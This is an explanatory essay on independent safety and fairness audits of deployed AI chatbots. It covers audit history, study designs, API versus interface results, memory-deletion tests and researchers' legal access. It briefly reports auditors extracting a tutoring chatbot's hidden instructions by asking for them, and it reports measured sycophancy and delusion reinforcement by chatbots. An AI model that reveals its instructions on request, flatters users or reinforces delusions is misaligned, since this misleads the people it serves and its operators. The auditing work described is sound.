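# Independent Safety and Fairness Audits of Deployed AI Tools

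## What an independent audit of an AI tool is

Auditing an AI tool means testing a particular product against a stated standard, according to a plan, and reporting the result to someone who can act on it. The audit is independent if the auditor neither makes nor sells the tool and the maker cannot control the auditor's conclusions. Auditors have tested hiring software, face-recognition services, criminal risk scores and general chatbots in this way, usually without help from the companies.

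In 2026, computer scientist Danaé Metaxa's research group at the University of Pennsylvania presented an audit of what chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude tell people about abortion law. As Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the researchers first compiled the law across the United States by procedure, week of pregnancy and exception. This compilation was their ground truth, the reference answers against which an auditor scores a tool. They then collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions that real people might ask. On average, about 78% of the answers were accurate, but the figure was 44% for North Dakota and 99% for Vermont.

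Others use "audit" more loosely. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that laws and policies may use the word for a company's self-assessment or for a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition in *AI auditing*, a survey that included 341 academic audits. They require an independent assessment with a named target, stated expectations and the aim of holding someone to account. This excludes studies of bias in a model that the researchers trained for the study, since nobody has to answer for that model.

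### How an audit differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers run on many models to compare them. The scores show a buyer which model did best on those questions, but not whether a given product is good enough for a given job. An auditor has to start from the job, and can borrow benchmark questions when they fit it.

A pre-release evaluation happens before the system reaches the public. Birhane and colleagues count it as an audit if the people who run it are separate from the people who built the system. However, the company can keep changing the product after release. Two products built on the same model (the trained program inside) can also behave quite differently, so an auditor of a deployed tool, one already in use, tests what users receive, which is the model along with the company's instructions to it, its filters, its memory and any search engine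 it uses.

Auditors who cannot get access to a product sometimes test a substitute. Birhane and colleagues cite an audit of the exam-monitoring service Proctorio that tested OpenCV, the open-source software on which Proctorio is built. Such findings apply to the product only to the extent that the company has not modified the open-source software.

The comparison with financial audits is the most likely to mislead, because a firm under financial audit must hand over its books, while an AI auditor, Metaxa notes, typically works from outside the company, without its consent or cooperation. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked at audit schemes in finance, transport, health care, environmental protection and other fields, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to get confidential information. A legal right of access would not be enough without records to inspect,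 so *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats documentation and system logs as part of what makes an AI system auditable.

Some researchers want AI auditing to become more like financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the leading AI developers, defines the practice as based on "deep, secure access to non-public information" and calls tests of public products "valuable but insufficient". That seems right for questions about a company's security or internal decisions. Outside tests can answer much of the narrower question of how a product treats its users, although they rarely explain why it behaves as it does.

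### Safety and fairness as things to count

Safety and fairness are too broad to test directly, so auditors measure specific quantities instead. A common measure of safety is the harmful-response rate, the share of a tool's answers to a set of test requests that graders mark as harmful. If an auditor asks a chatbot 200 questions about combining medicines and pharmacists judge 14 of the answers dangerous, the rate is 7%. That rate applies only to those 200 questions, and harder questions would probably raise it.

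In most audits, a tool is fair if it treats comparable people alike. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 of 100 CVs when they carry men's names and 48 of the same 100 when they carry women's names, a gap of 12 percentage points. Auditors also use several other fairness formulas, which can give conflicting results. The abortion-law audit produced figures on both safety and fairness. The 78% figure bears on safety because a wrong answer can lead someone into medical or legal trouble. The difference in accuracy between North Dakota and Vermont bears on fairness because accuracy was much lower in the states with the tightest restrictions.

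### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The audit method predates AI tools. US activists began visiting housing providers in the 1940s to see whether they treated people of different races equally, according to *AI Auditing*, a university lecture by Head and Metaxa. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces the first published account to New York. In November 1953 and March 1954, a local civil rights committee sent a Black tester to each of 27 property firms, followed by a white tester with an identical request, and found discrimination at 22 of them. This procedure is a paired test, in which two approaches differ only in a sign of group membership.

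In the 1960s, campaigners began using paired tests for enforcement. In August 1960, a Brooklyn landlord told a Black family that a flat was taken. Over the next five days, white callers heard that it was still available, while callers who said they were Black heard that it had been rented. Oh and Yinger report that in Chicago in 1966, testers working with Martin Luther King's movement gathered enough evidence for 74 complaints against 16 brokers.

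In 1967 the research institute Political and Economic Planning also tested employers in Britain, sending them matched applicants as part of a survey that the Race Relations Board and another public body had requested (Hansard, 1967). Of the 40 white British testers, 15 received a positive response, compared with 10 of 40 Hungarian testers and 1 of 40 West Indian or Asian testers. Heath (2019), in *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market*, credits the results with helping to persuade the government to pass the Race Relations Act of 1968. He excluded them from his own analysis of trends because the institute had tested only firms that migrants had already accused of discrimination, and those firms don't represent British employers in general.

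Measuring how common discrimination is takes a proper sample. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) attempted one in the spring of 1977, when roughly 300 matched pairs of Black and white testers answered newspaper advertisements in 40 metropolitan areas. The official record is HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979). Paper applications later made large samples easier to collect. For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback, as Head and Metaxa report.

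All of these tests caught people discriminating. The standard early example involving a computer is SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines built with IBM and launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using it to book seats on most airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) reports that American's staff noticed agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when it was not the best one. They chose ranking criteria that moved American's own flights up the list, a practice they called "screen science".

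Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from SABRE's results and compiled data on the pattern. Metaxa counts this among the earliest known AI audits, though that stretches the term because SABRE ranked flights by fixed rules. The rivals also had a commercial stake in the findings. Their data carried weight because a regulator, the US Civil Aeronautics Board, opened an investigation in 1983. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the bias and testified that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating the system.

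In 1984 the Board banned display bias and required booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. *Airline Competition* (1986), by the congressional watchdog GAO, confirmed that the systems had listed their owners' flights first before those rules. Disputes still arose under the ban. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that in June 1986 Delta accused American of keeping two sets of flight durations, one for SABRE, which ranked shorter flights higher, and another that it did not disclose. The ban lasted until 2004, when the government deregulated booking systems and, according to the Federal Register (2004), kept the display rule for only a final six months.

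Sandvig and colleagues took SABRE as the starting point for a general method and proposed to audit online platforms much as economists had audited landlords. A housing study estimates how common discrimination is across many landlords, none of whom matters much individually. An algorithm audit usually has a single powerful target, which makes it closer to investigative reporting and likely to meet organised corporate opposition. The 1967 British job tests resemble algorithm audits in that they chose firms already under suspicion, which is a flaw in a survey but normal practice in an audit.

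Their paper compares five designs:

- Auditors read the program's code.
- They ask ordinary users what the platform shows them, or collect users' own records.
- They send the platform repeated automated queries, as a journalist did to count 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix.
- They create simulated users, also called sock puppets: test accounts that pose as real people.
- They recruit real people to carry out set tasks and save the results.

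Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading a program's code would work as an audit, even though it sounds like the most thorough method. No programmer writes a line that tells the computer to discriminate by race, and harmful behaviour may appear only when a program processes particular data. They preferred recruiting real people as testers, largely because US computer-crime law made automated queries and false accounts risky.

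Several members of that research community, including Sandvig and Metaxa, later wrote a book for general readers as part of the eleven-author Marquand House Collective (2026). *Auditing AI* covers the steps of an audit, the interpretation of its results and what should follow. A review of the book, HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), recounts one of its cases, in which auditors examined a proposed formula for ranking patients who needed a kidney transplant. They found disparities by age, gender, geography and race, and their findings forced a debate about who should get the chance to live longer. Measuring such disparities does not settle which of them are acceptable.

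### Who audits, and who pays

Auditors in other industries classify audits by the auditor's relation to the company. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires examines the product, as when a city checks a face-recognition system it is buying. In a third-party audit, an outsider is brought in to examine it. Raji and colleagues, who describe this scheme, add that by convention the scheme leaves out journalists, academics and nonprofits who investigate on their own initiative. However, the AI Now Institute, a US research group, counts them as third-party auditors, and they have done much of the best-known auditing work in AI.

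The labels are even less clear when the audited company pays the auditor. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor under contract to the company "internal", including the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms. It is more useful to ask who chooses the auditor, who pays and who decides what gets published.

University groups such as Metaxa's generally rely on salaries and research grants. Grants can have corporate ties too. The ESC Center's *Auditing AI Book Released* lists the MacArthur Foundation and a technology-ethics laboratory that Notre Dame runs with IBM among the funders of the Marquand House book. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy nonprofit that tested Amazon's face-recognition service in 2018, depends on members and donors. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated criminal risk scores in 2016,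 relies mainly on donations, while public broadcasters that test chatbots use licence fees or taxes.

Taxpayers also fund national testing laboratories, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has long tested face-recognition programs from many vendors. Public funding keeps a laboratory financially independent of the vendors, but it does not guarantee that the laboratory measures the right things. Raji and colleagues point out that NIST's regular tests did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after a small outside audit called Gender Shades had done so.

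Companies often pay the specialist evaluators who examine their products. The hiring-software firm HireVue paid the consultancy ORCAA for an audit, and Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts that followed as a warning of what can happen when the client manages publication. A paid audit can still have value, but the auditor is not independent in the sense used here if the contract lets the company edit or withhold the findings.

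### The steps of an audit

In this example, a letting company's website has a chatbot that asks would-be tenants about their income, job and past rentals, then either offers a viewing or turns them down. The company and all the numbers below are invented. A tenants' association hears from several Black applicants whom the chatbot rejected despite good incomes, and takes their complaints to a university group.

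Birhane and colleagues call this opening stage harms discovery. It leads the group to ask whether the chatbot offers fewer viewings to people whose names are common among Black Americans. Next, the researchers choose a standard. Fair-housing law forbids racial discrimination, and before testing, they write down that they will treat a gap of more than five percentage points as a failure. Setting the threshold in advance stops them, or the company, from changing it once the results are in.

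The researchers then access the chatbot through its public website, as any renter would, and record the date of every conversation because the company can change the chatbot at any time. They write 400 test pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, and toss a coin to decide which application in each pair goes first. Because a chatbot can also answer the same message differently on two occasions, they send 100 more pairs in which the applications are identical, to measure how often its answers differ by chance.

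Two graders read each conversation with the name hidden and mark whether the chatbot offered a viewing. A third settles disagreements. The researchers then restore the names and find that the chatbot offered viewings to 300 of the 400 white-named applicants (75%) and 248 of the 400 Black-named applicants (62%), a gap of 13 percentage points.

The chatbot treated both applicants alike in 324 of the 400 pairs. It offered a viewing only to the white-named applicant in 64 pairs and only to the Black-named applicant in 12, a difference of 52 pairs, or 13% of the total. The 100 identical pairs help the researchers judge how much of the unequal treatment was due to chance.

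The group sends its findings to the company and gives it three weeks to reply. It then publishes the report with the reply attached, and gives copies to the tenants' association and the housing regulator. The company says it has rewritten the chatbot's instructions. Six months later the researchers do a re-audit, repeating the test to see what has changed. They keep the design but write new applications, because a company that has seen the old ones could tune its chatbot to pass them, much as Delta suspected American of supplying SABRE with flattering flight times.

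## Testing the product people use, or the model behind it

The researchers in the letting-company example tested the chatbot through its website, as a renter would. In many studies of the big chatbots, researchers instead send questions through an API, a programming connection that lets software reach the model without the consumer app, and treat the answers as evidence about the product. An API test can cover thousands of questions cheaply, but it bypasses much of what the company has built around the model. In 2026 two research groups measured how much difference that makes.

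### What happens between a message and its reply

When someone types into a chatbot's interface (the app or web page), the model usually receives more than the typed message, and the company may alter or block what comes back. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a chain of components between the model and the product, including safety filters, memory and tools. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide the chain into nine layers and compare the two routes at each one. These are the layers that matter most to an auditor:

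| Layer | Through the interface | Through an ordinary API test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (the "system prompt") | The company adds text that the user never sees | Missing, unless the tester writes some |
| Memory and personal settings | The product can add facts from earlier chats | Missing |
| Search and other tools | The product may use them unasked | Off, unless the tester turns them on |
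| Routing between models | The company may pick the model by account, by experiment or by how sensitive the message is | Missing; the tester names one model |
| Filters and later editing | The company may block or change a reply | The product's own filters may be missing |
| Randomness and reasoning time | The company chooses | The tester can set some of these |

The layers also affect one another. Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace mental-health chatbot to which an employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A second program classifies all of this as a mental-health crisis, the model writes a crisis response, and the company receives a formal report about a moment of stress. A test of the model alone would not reveal this problem, because the model's response followed from the earlier steps.

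### The same questions by both routes

Between 6 March and 24 May 2026, Wang and colleagues put identical questions to seven chatbot products (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) and to the API version closest to each. The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six of these cover general abilities such as arithmetic and common sense, with 28,659 questions in total. Testing through the chatbot interface is slow, so the researchers used a shortened set of 858. They added 200 questions about social stereotypes, 200 about specialist facts, and 100 pairs of posts that test for sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. They ran every question five times on each product and API version, producing about 102,000 answers.

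The comparison only works if the two routes differ in nothing else, so the researchers controlled what they could:

- **Timing.** Their software waited until every session had a question ready, then sent it by both routes within seconds. An update to the model was therefore unlikely to affect one route and not the other.
- **Accounts.** They opened new accounts, on the same paid plan within each company, and turned off memory and chat history. Each run had a new browser profile and each question a new chat.
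- **Tools.** They switched off search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's search had no off switch, so they began every Gemini question, on both routes, by asking the model not to search.

An appendix instead describes asking all 200 stereotype questions one after another in a single session. The researchers reran that test on two products with a new chat for each question and got almost the same scores (83.1% instead of 84.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5), so the inconsistency probably matters little.

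On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher in accuracy than the interface, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Wang and colleagues also measured consistency as test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. If a model answers a question correctly in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs agree, or 60%. Average agreement was higher by API (96.9%) than through the interface (94.8%). Pairs of runs therefore disagreed about two-thirds more often through the interface, at 5.2% compared with 3.1% by API.

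The gaps varied a good deal by product. In this table a positive number means that the API did better, and the last two columns give the gaps on the stereotype and sycophancy tests:

| Product | Accuracy, all tests | Test-retest agreement | Stereotypes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | +4.6 | +5.6 | +2.0 | +9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | +4.3 | +1.1 | +3.0 | +19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +4.6 | +28.4 |
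| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.6 | +0.9 | +1.5 | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.4 | +0.7 | +3.4 | +11.0 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | +2.4 | +3.9 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | +1.9 | +1.6 | +2.9 | +7.8 |

The sycophancy test accounts for much of the API's overall average lead. The API scored 11.9 points better than the interface on that test, and a simple average of about 2.4 points better on the other eight. The test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post in which the forum sided with the writer is paired with a version rewritten to put the writer at fault. A chatbot counts as sycophantic if it clears the writer in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the interface, and Gemini 3 Flash Fast did so in 14% and 33%. An auditor who tested only the API would have reported less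 than half of the sycophancy found in these two products' interfaces.

Each question in the stereotype test, BBQ, is about two people in a short story and has three possible answers, one of which is "Not enough information." Through the API, GPT 5.4 Thinking answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, and GPT 5.3 Instant answered 91.5%. In the interface, GPT 5.3 Instant did better, with 93.9% against 90.8%. This reversal is weaker evidence than the sycophancy result because chance could explain part of it. In a separate check, GPT 5.3 Instant's score on the same questions ranged from 90.7% to 93.9% across three accounts.

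API tests and tests of the products themselves ranked the seven products in only loosely similar orders. Wang and colleagues calculated a rank correlation for each benchmark, where 1 means the two orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52 across the benchmarks. It was 0.96 on the specialist facts, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on a general-knowledge test where every product scored between about 92% and 96%. An API test is therefore fairly reliable for telling a strong product from a weak one, but not for choosing between close rivals.

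### Why changing the API settings did not close the gap

Testers might be able to narrow the gap by restoring the missing layers. Wang and colleagues first tried this with the hidden instructions. For five of the seven products, they placed publicly circulated copies of the instructions before each API question. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the interface's 94.8%. This suggests that hidden instructions explain much of the difference in consistency.

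Adding the instructions to the API had an erratic effect on accuracy, and 22 of 45 comparisons with the interface still showed a significant gap. On the sycophancy test, the instructions lowered GPT 5.4 Thinking's API score from 84.8% to 73.4%, near the interface's 75.6%. They raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 79.2% to 88.0%, further from its interface score of 68.1%. On a common-sense test, they lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's score from 88.3% to 63.0%, although it scored 91.3% in the interface.

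The researchers then varied the API's randomness and reasoning settings for four models on two benchmarks. Changing the randomness did not significantly affect accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and changing the reasoning time significantly affected it in only one.

Outsiders cannot reproduce the remaining layers. The circulated instructions may be incomplete or out of date, and the API has no setting that matches the product's routing or filters. The companies also generally do not disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the interface. Wang and colleagues had to match versions by name and documentation, so part of the gap may come from comparing two slightly different models. This is the study's main limitation, and it means the results cannot show which layer is responsible. It matters less for judging whether API scores describe the product,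 because an unannounced difference between the models would mislead an API tester just as much as a missing filter.

### Long conversations and silent updates

Benchmark questions are short, whereas some of the most serious complaints about chatbots involve long personal conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes over 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages, on topics such as vaccine conspiracies or feelings of special power. Another AI model, Kimi K2, then wrote the user's later messages, in the role of a trusting person who could be led into delusional thinking. For the interface conversations, research assistants pasted the messages back and forth by hand.

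Two assistants marked each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3 for strength and agreed with each other only moderately. The scores below are the average total strength per reply:

| Model and behaviour | API | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 |
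| GPT-4o, helpful | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, harmful | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| GPT-5, helpful | 5.05 | 3.22 |

Testing through the API made GPT-4o look worse than it was in the product and GPT-5 look better, which exaggerated the improvement between the two models. GPT-5's harmful score was less than a sixth of GPT-4o's through the API, but about a third of it in the interface.

GPT-4o's gap is large compared with the margin of error. GPT-5's difference in harmful behaviour, 0.31, is smaller than the standard error of either score, so it could easily be chance, though the scores for helpful behaviour differ in the same direction. GPT-4o reinforced delusions more by API in the early turns, but after about the fifteenth turn the results from the two routes were much the same.

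OpenAI's documentation described these API versions as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT, so outsiders had no better match. Routing is one possible explanation for the gap. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a slower reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that this happens through the API.

The researchers also compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. Both tests used the same 14 opening messages and the same AI grader. In August, the GPT-5 version scored roughly ten times higher for harmful behaviour than for helpful behaviour. By October, the balance had reversed by a similar margin, although the API version had the same name. A change in how the researchers ran the test could in principle explain the reversal, but GPT-4o's results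 stayed about the same, so an unannounced update to GPT-5 is more likely.

The version's full name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", and "latest" indicates that OpenAI could replace the model behind it. Companies also offer versions with a date in the name, such as the one Wang and colleagues used for GPT 5.4. A dated version is better for repeating a test, but the product may change while the dated version stays the same. So a result from August may not describe the product in October, even if the model's name is the same.

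### When a copy will do

Auditors who cannot put enough questions through the real chatbot sometimes build a copy, by taking the underlying model through its API and adding the product's hidden instructions. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, suggest that they decide by working through four questions:

1. Do the auditors have the time and money to test the real chatbot? If so, they probably don't need a copy.
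2. Do they know which model the chatbot uses, and can they reach it by API? If not, the copy is unlikely to be faithful.
3. Do they know the hidden instructions? Again, if not, the copy is unlikely to be faithful.
4. Does the chatbot have extra safeguards that they cannot reproduce? A copy may still be useful, but they should not judge it on anything those safeguards are meant to affect.

Auditors who test a copy of a chatbot should also ask the real one a small set of questions to check that the two behave alike.

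Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, Khanmigo, was a reasonable candidate for copying when Harvey and colleagues considered it. The company had named the model, and in October 2024 the researchers obtained what looked like the hidden instructions by asking the chatbot for them. But Khanmigo uses a calculator for numerical problems, which a copy would lack, so the copy's arithmetic mistakes would not be evidence about the real product.

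Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was a poor candidate for copying because it runs on Amazon's own private model. Harvey and colleagues tested the real Rufus by hand with 720 questions, then built a copy anyway, using a small OpenAI model and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's. The copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so they could not score its answers as right or wrong. They could only compare how often each chatbot asked for clarification or said it lacked information, and on that measure the two agreed for more than 90% of identical questions.

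This figure is less impressive than it sounds if unsure replies are rare. Two unrelated chatbots that each gave an unsure reply to a random 5% of questions would agree 90.5% of the time, since both would be sure on 0.95 × 0.95 of the questions and both unsure on 0.05 × 0.05. A better check would be whether the copy gives unsure replies to the same questions as the original. The copy did reproduce the general pattern that Harvey and colleagues had found in Rufus, with worse replies to some dialects than to standard American English.

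The same rule applies to ordinary API tests of ChatGPT or Claude. These tests in effect examine a copy of the product, usually without its hidden instructions, and researchers often don't check the copy against the real product.

### A feature that exists only in the product

A chatbot's long-term memory keeps facts about a user from one conversation to the next. The companies' APIs do not include this feature, so auditors cannot test it through them. A tester could build a memory system and connect it to the model, but would then be testing that system instead of the company's.

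In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika through their web interfaces. They ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people with about 83 personal facts each, including facts about their health, money and family. They chose unusual details so that a chatbot that repeated one had probably stored it rather than guessed it. In one set of tests, the simulated users mentioned these facts while asking for help with everyday tasks, and never asked the chatbot to remember anything. In the other set, they pasted in a text, such as an email, containing the facts and memory phrases such as "remember", then asked for help with the text.

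The researchers then deleted the chat history but left the stored memory in place. To look for the facts, they read the page where each product shows users what it remembers, and they asked the chatbot about each fact directly. In the tests without memory phrases, direct questions recovered more facts in every product except Claude, where the two methods gave the same total. The average difference was 21 percentage points. ChatGPT's memory page listed about 40% of the facts, while direct questions recovered about 71%. In the same tests, the memory pages of Gemini and Copilot listed none of the facts they had stored.

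Next, the researchers deleted everything the products allowed them to delete, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five products still gave some correct answers. The rate of correct answers, averaged over both sets of tests and the different kinds of questions, was 2% for Claude, 4% for Gemini, 10% for Copilot, 15% for Replika and 18% for ChatGPT. A few of these answers could be lucky guesses, since some facts, such as relationship status, have only a handful of likely values. The exact rates are also uncertain because the study used only two invented people. Even so, it tests whether the delete button works, which matters to users and can't be checked through an API.

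The study also shows that interface testing can be difficult. The researchers had to drop Meta AI and Perplexity because both products removed their memory features during the study. They excluded Grok because it blocked automated use, and Mistral's chatbot because its free accounts allowed only about 25 messages a day. They logged in by hand to get past security checks, and the remaining tests took about 400 hours to run.

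### What each kind of test can support

Aviation safety testers look for faults at the level where they occur, so they test the assembled aircraft for faults in how its parts work together. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for the same practice in AI. They screened 4,259 documents from searches that ended in November 2024 and found 58 about audits of how an AI system's parts fit together or how the system fits its surroundings. About two-thirds of these proposed an approach without applying an existing one. Few measured anything specific to the connections between parts. For example, only about one in ten checked whether components were compatible.

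Most of the audits also had no external auditor. Davis and colleagues link this to access, because the people who can see how the parts connect usually work for the company.

Outsiders have reason to test through the API because testing through the product's interface is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 interface questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services or triggering bot detection. At that pace, five runs of their full set through one product would take about six days without a break. Through an API, a tester can send questions in large batches, rerun them on a dated version of the model, and change one setting at a time to see its effect. This makes an API well suited to comparing models under fixed conditions, studying the effect of a particular instruction, or searching a large number of questions for possible problems. The results apply to the model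 and settings tested, and they are evidence about the product only if someone has checked that it behaves the same way.

An interface test supports a more direct claim about what a certain kind of account received on certain dates, but the result still depends on how the auditor set up the account. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and most search to make a fair comparison, so their interface results describe a product with fewer features than the one many people use. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which also excluded earlier conversations. Neither study shows how a chatbot responds to someone who has used it for months.

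The two methods work well together if the auditor searches widely by API and then repeats part of the test in the interface. Suppose that 2% of the answers to 10,000 questions are harmful by API, and that a random 400 of the same questions produce 20 harmful answers in the interface. The auditor should then report 5% as the estimate for the product and 2% as a result about the model. The 400 questions have to be chosen at random from the whole set because an auditor who repeated only those that caused trouble by API would miss any harm that arises only in the interface.

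## What auditors may test and see: law, data access and company permission

The tests described so far needed little more than an account, which anyone can open but the company can close. Auditors can also join a company's researcher programme, request data under a law, or sign a contract to work inside the company. They usually see the most under a contract, but the company can often end it or limit what they publish. A legal right to data applies to fewer companies but is harder to take away.

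### Testing as an ordinary user

An auditor with an ordinary account sees what any customer sees and is bound by the same terms of service, which often forbid things that auditors need to do. OpenAI's terms, for example, have barred users from extracting answers automatically and from bypassing its safeguards. An auditor who uses a script to collect answers from the ChatGPT website may therefore break the contract, even for a harmless purpose.

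The most likely penalty is an account ban. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts they saw. A ban during an audit can ruin it, because the auditor cannot finish the comparison or repeat it later.

Computer-crime law used to look like the greater threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised, using a fake profile on a site that bans them would be a crime. Sandvig and several other researchers challenged the law in 2016, suing the US government, and in March 2020 a federal court concluded that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly. In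 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy may not cover auditors who measure racial bias.

Companies can still sue for breach of contract. The analytics firm hiQ Labs persuaded an appeals court that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably did not break the US computer-crime law, but in 2022 a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A university group auditing a chatbot could face a similar claim if it has accepted the chatbot's terms. The law also varies by country, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for research.

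### Safe harbours for outside testers

A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from bans or lawsuits. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. They also asked companies to promise to protect these researchers' accounts, either by letting an independent body such as a university approve researchers in advance, or at least by explaining bans and hearing appeals. Account protection matters because a company can stop an audit by closing the researchers' accounts, even if it never sues them.

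Several companies had already made the legal promise to security researchers, but with limits. Longpre and colleagues pointed out that Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, but it remained unclear which activities this covered.

Their follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), asked companies to accept reports of all kinds of flaws and to offer a safe harbour to the people who send them. It also proposed a standard report form and a shared centre to pass reports on, because a trick that works on one chatbot often works on others.

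Researchers' protection in 2026 still depends heavily on whether the flaw they find counts as a security problem. OpenAI asks people who report a security vulnerability not to publicise it before it is fixed, and directs AI safety issues to separate channels. Google's bug-reporting programme for AI, which began in October 2025, sends complaints about the content of answers to ordinary product feedback. Someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data has clearly found a security flaw, but a researcher who finds that it gives women worse medical advice probably has not, and would need to check what protection the company has promised before relying on it. HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a model safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, but it protects researchers only when the company whose product they test has adopted it.

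A company's promise to auditors, however generous, binds only that company, so a prosecutor or a copyright owner whose work appears in the test results could still take legal action. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls on both policymakers and developers to create safe harbours. It would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, so that careless testers remain liable for harm.

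### Researcher programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered outside researchers free API credit, up to $1,000 each in OpenAI's programme. The credit lets a small group run a larger test, but the group still sees only the model's answers. Each company also chooses whom to support and can close its programme.

Government testing bodies can face the same uncertainty. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A university group or newsroom has even less reason than a national institute to count on a company's cooperation.

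### A legal right to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes part of this decision away from the company. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a large platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must examine either risks the Act covers, such as harm to fundamental rights, public health or elections, or the platform's efforts to reduce those risks.

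If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The regulator decides, and can end access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. The data can include records of what a platform recommended or removed, and the results of its own tests of new features.

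Article 40 also gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, a simpler right to access data that is already public on the platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing this kind of access.

These rights apply only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot can come under the Act as part of a designated service, as Grok does on X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features. The Commission can also designate a chatbot's own search service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether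 to designate it. Without a designation, Article 40 gives researchers no right to a stand-alone chatbot's data, however many people use it.

For chatbots, the most useful records might be those showing which model answered each message, since outsiders can't see this. Samples of real conversations would help too, but they are so private that a regulator would probably set strict conditions on access. Auditors of government tools can also request records under public-records laws.

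### Contracts for inside access

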